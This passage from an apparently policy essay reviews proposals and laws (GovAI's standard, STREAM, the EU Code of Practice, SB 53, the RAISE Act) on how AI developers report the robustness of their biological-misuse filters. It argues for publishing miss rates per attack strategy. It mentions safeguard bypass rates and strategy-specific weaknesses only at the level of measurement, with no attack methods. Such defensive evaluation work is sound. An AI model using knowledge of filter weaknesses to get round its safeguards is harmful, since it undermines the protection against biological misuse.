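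GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks for the most specific figures. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false alarm rates on harmless prompts. They would also use a standard method to report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. These figures cover most of the second table above. But a breakdown by risk category separates attacks by subject rather than by strategy, so a filter that was weak against one strategy in every category could still look moderately good in all of them.

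*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already sets a detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology benchmarks. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. The standard doesn't cover how well a model's filters resist attack, but a similar group could agree on the columns of a safeguard report.

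### What the law asks for

In the European Union, the main document is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

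Developers who sign the Code agree to carry out a full assessment of systemic risks before they release a model and to report their measures to the EU's AI Office. They recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. They must also review their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think that their safeguards have weakened, or are likely to weaken, so much that the framework is no longer adequate. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, and EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers send. Developers could therefore send the AI Office the names of attack strategies that they would rather not publish.

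The Code also requires developers to test models with methods that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse them, according to the summary of one of its appendices in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This is the closest the Code comes to setting a minimum search effort, although it concerns model evaluations in general. The Code does not require developers to report a miss rate for each strategy. But it says that the detail of reports should be proportionate to the risk, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for these rates when a developer relies on filters to make a dangerous model safe to release.

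California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The framework must disclose the developer's practices for reducing risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The law lets developers choose their own measures, so a company can describe its filters without reporting error rates by attack strategy. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

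Laws of this kind depend heavily on what developers put in their own frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and noted that new legislation increasingly treats such documents as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. A regulator has little to enforce if a company promises only to test its safeguards "thoroughly". But anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish the number of prompts, the number of misses and the search effort for each coded strategy.
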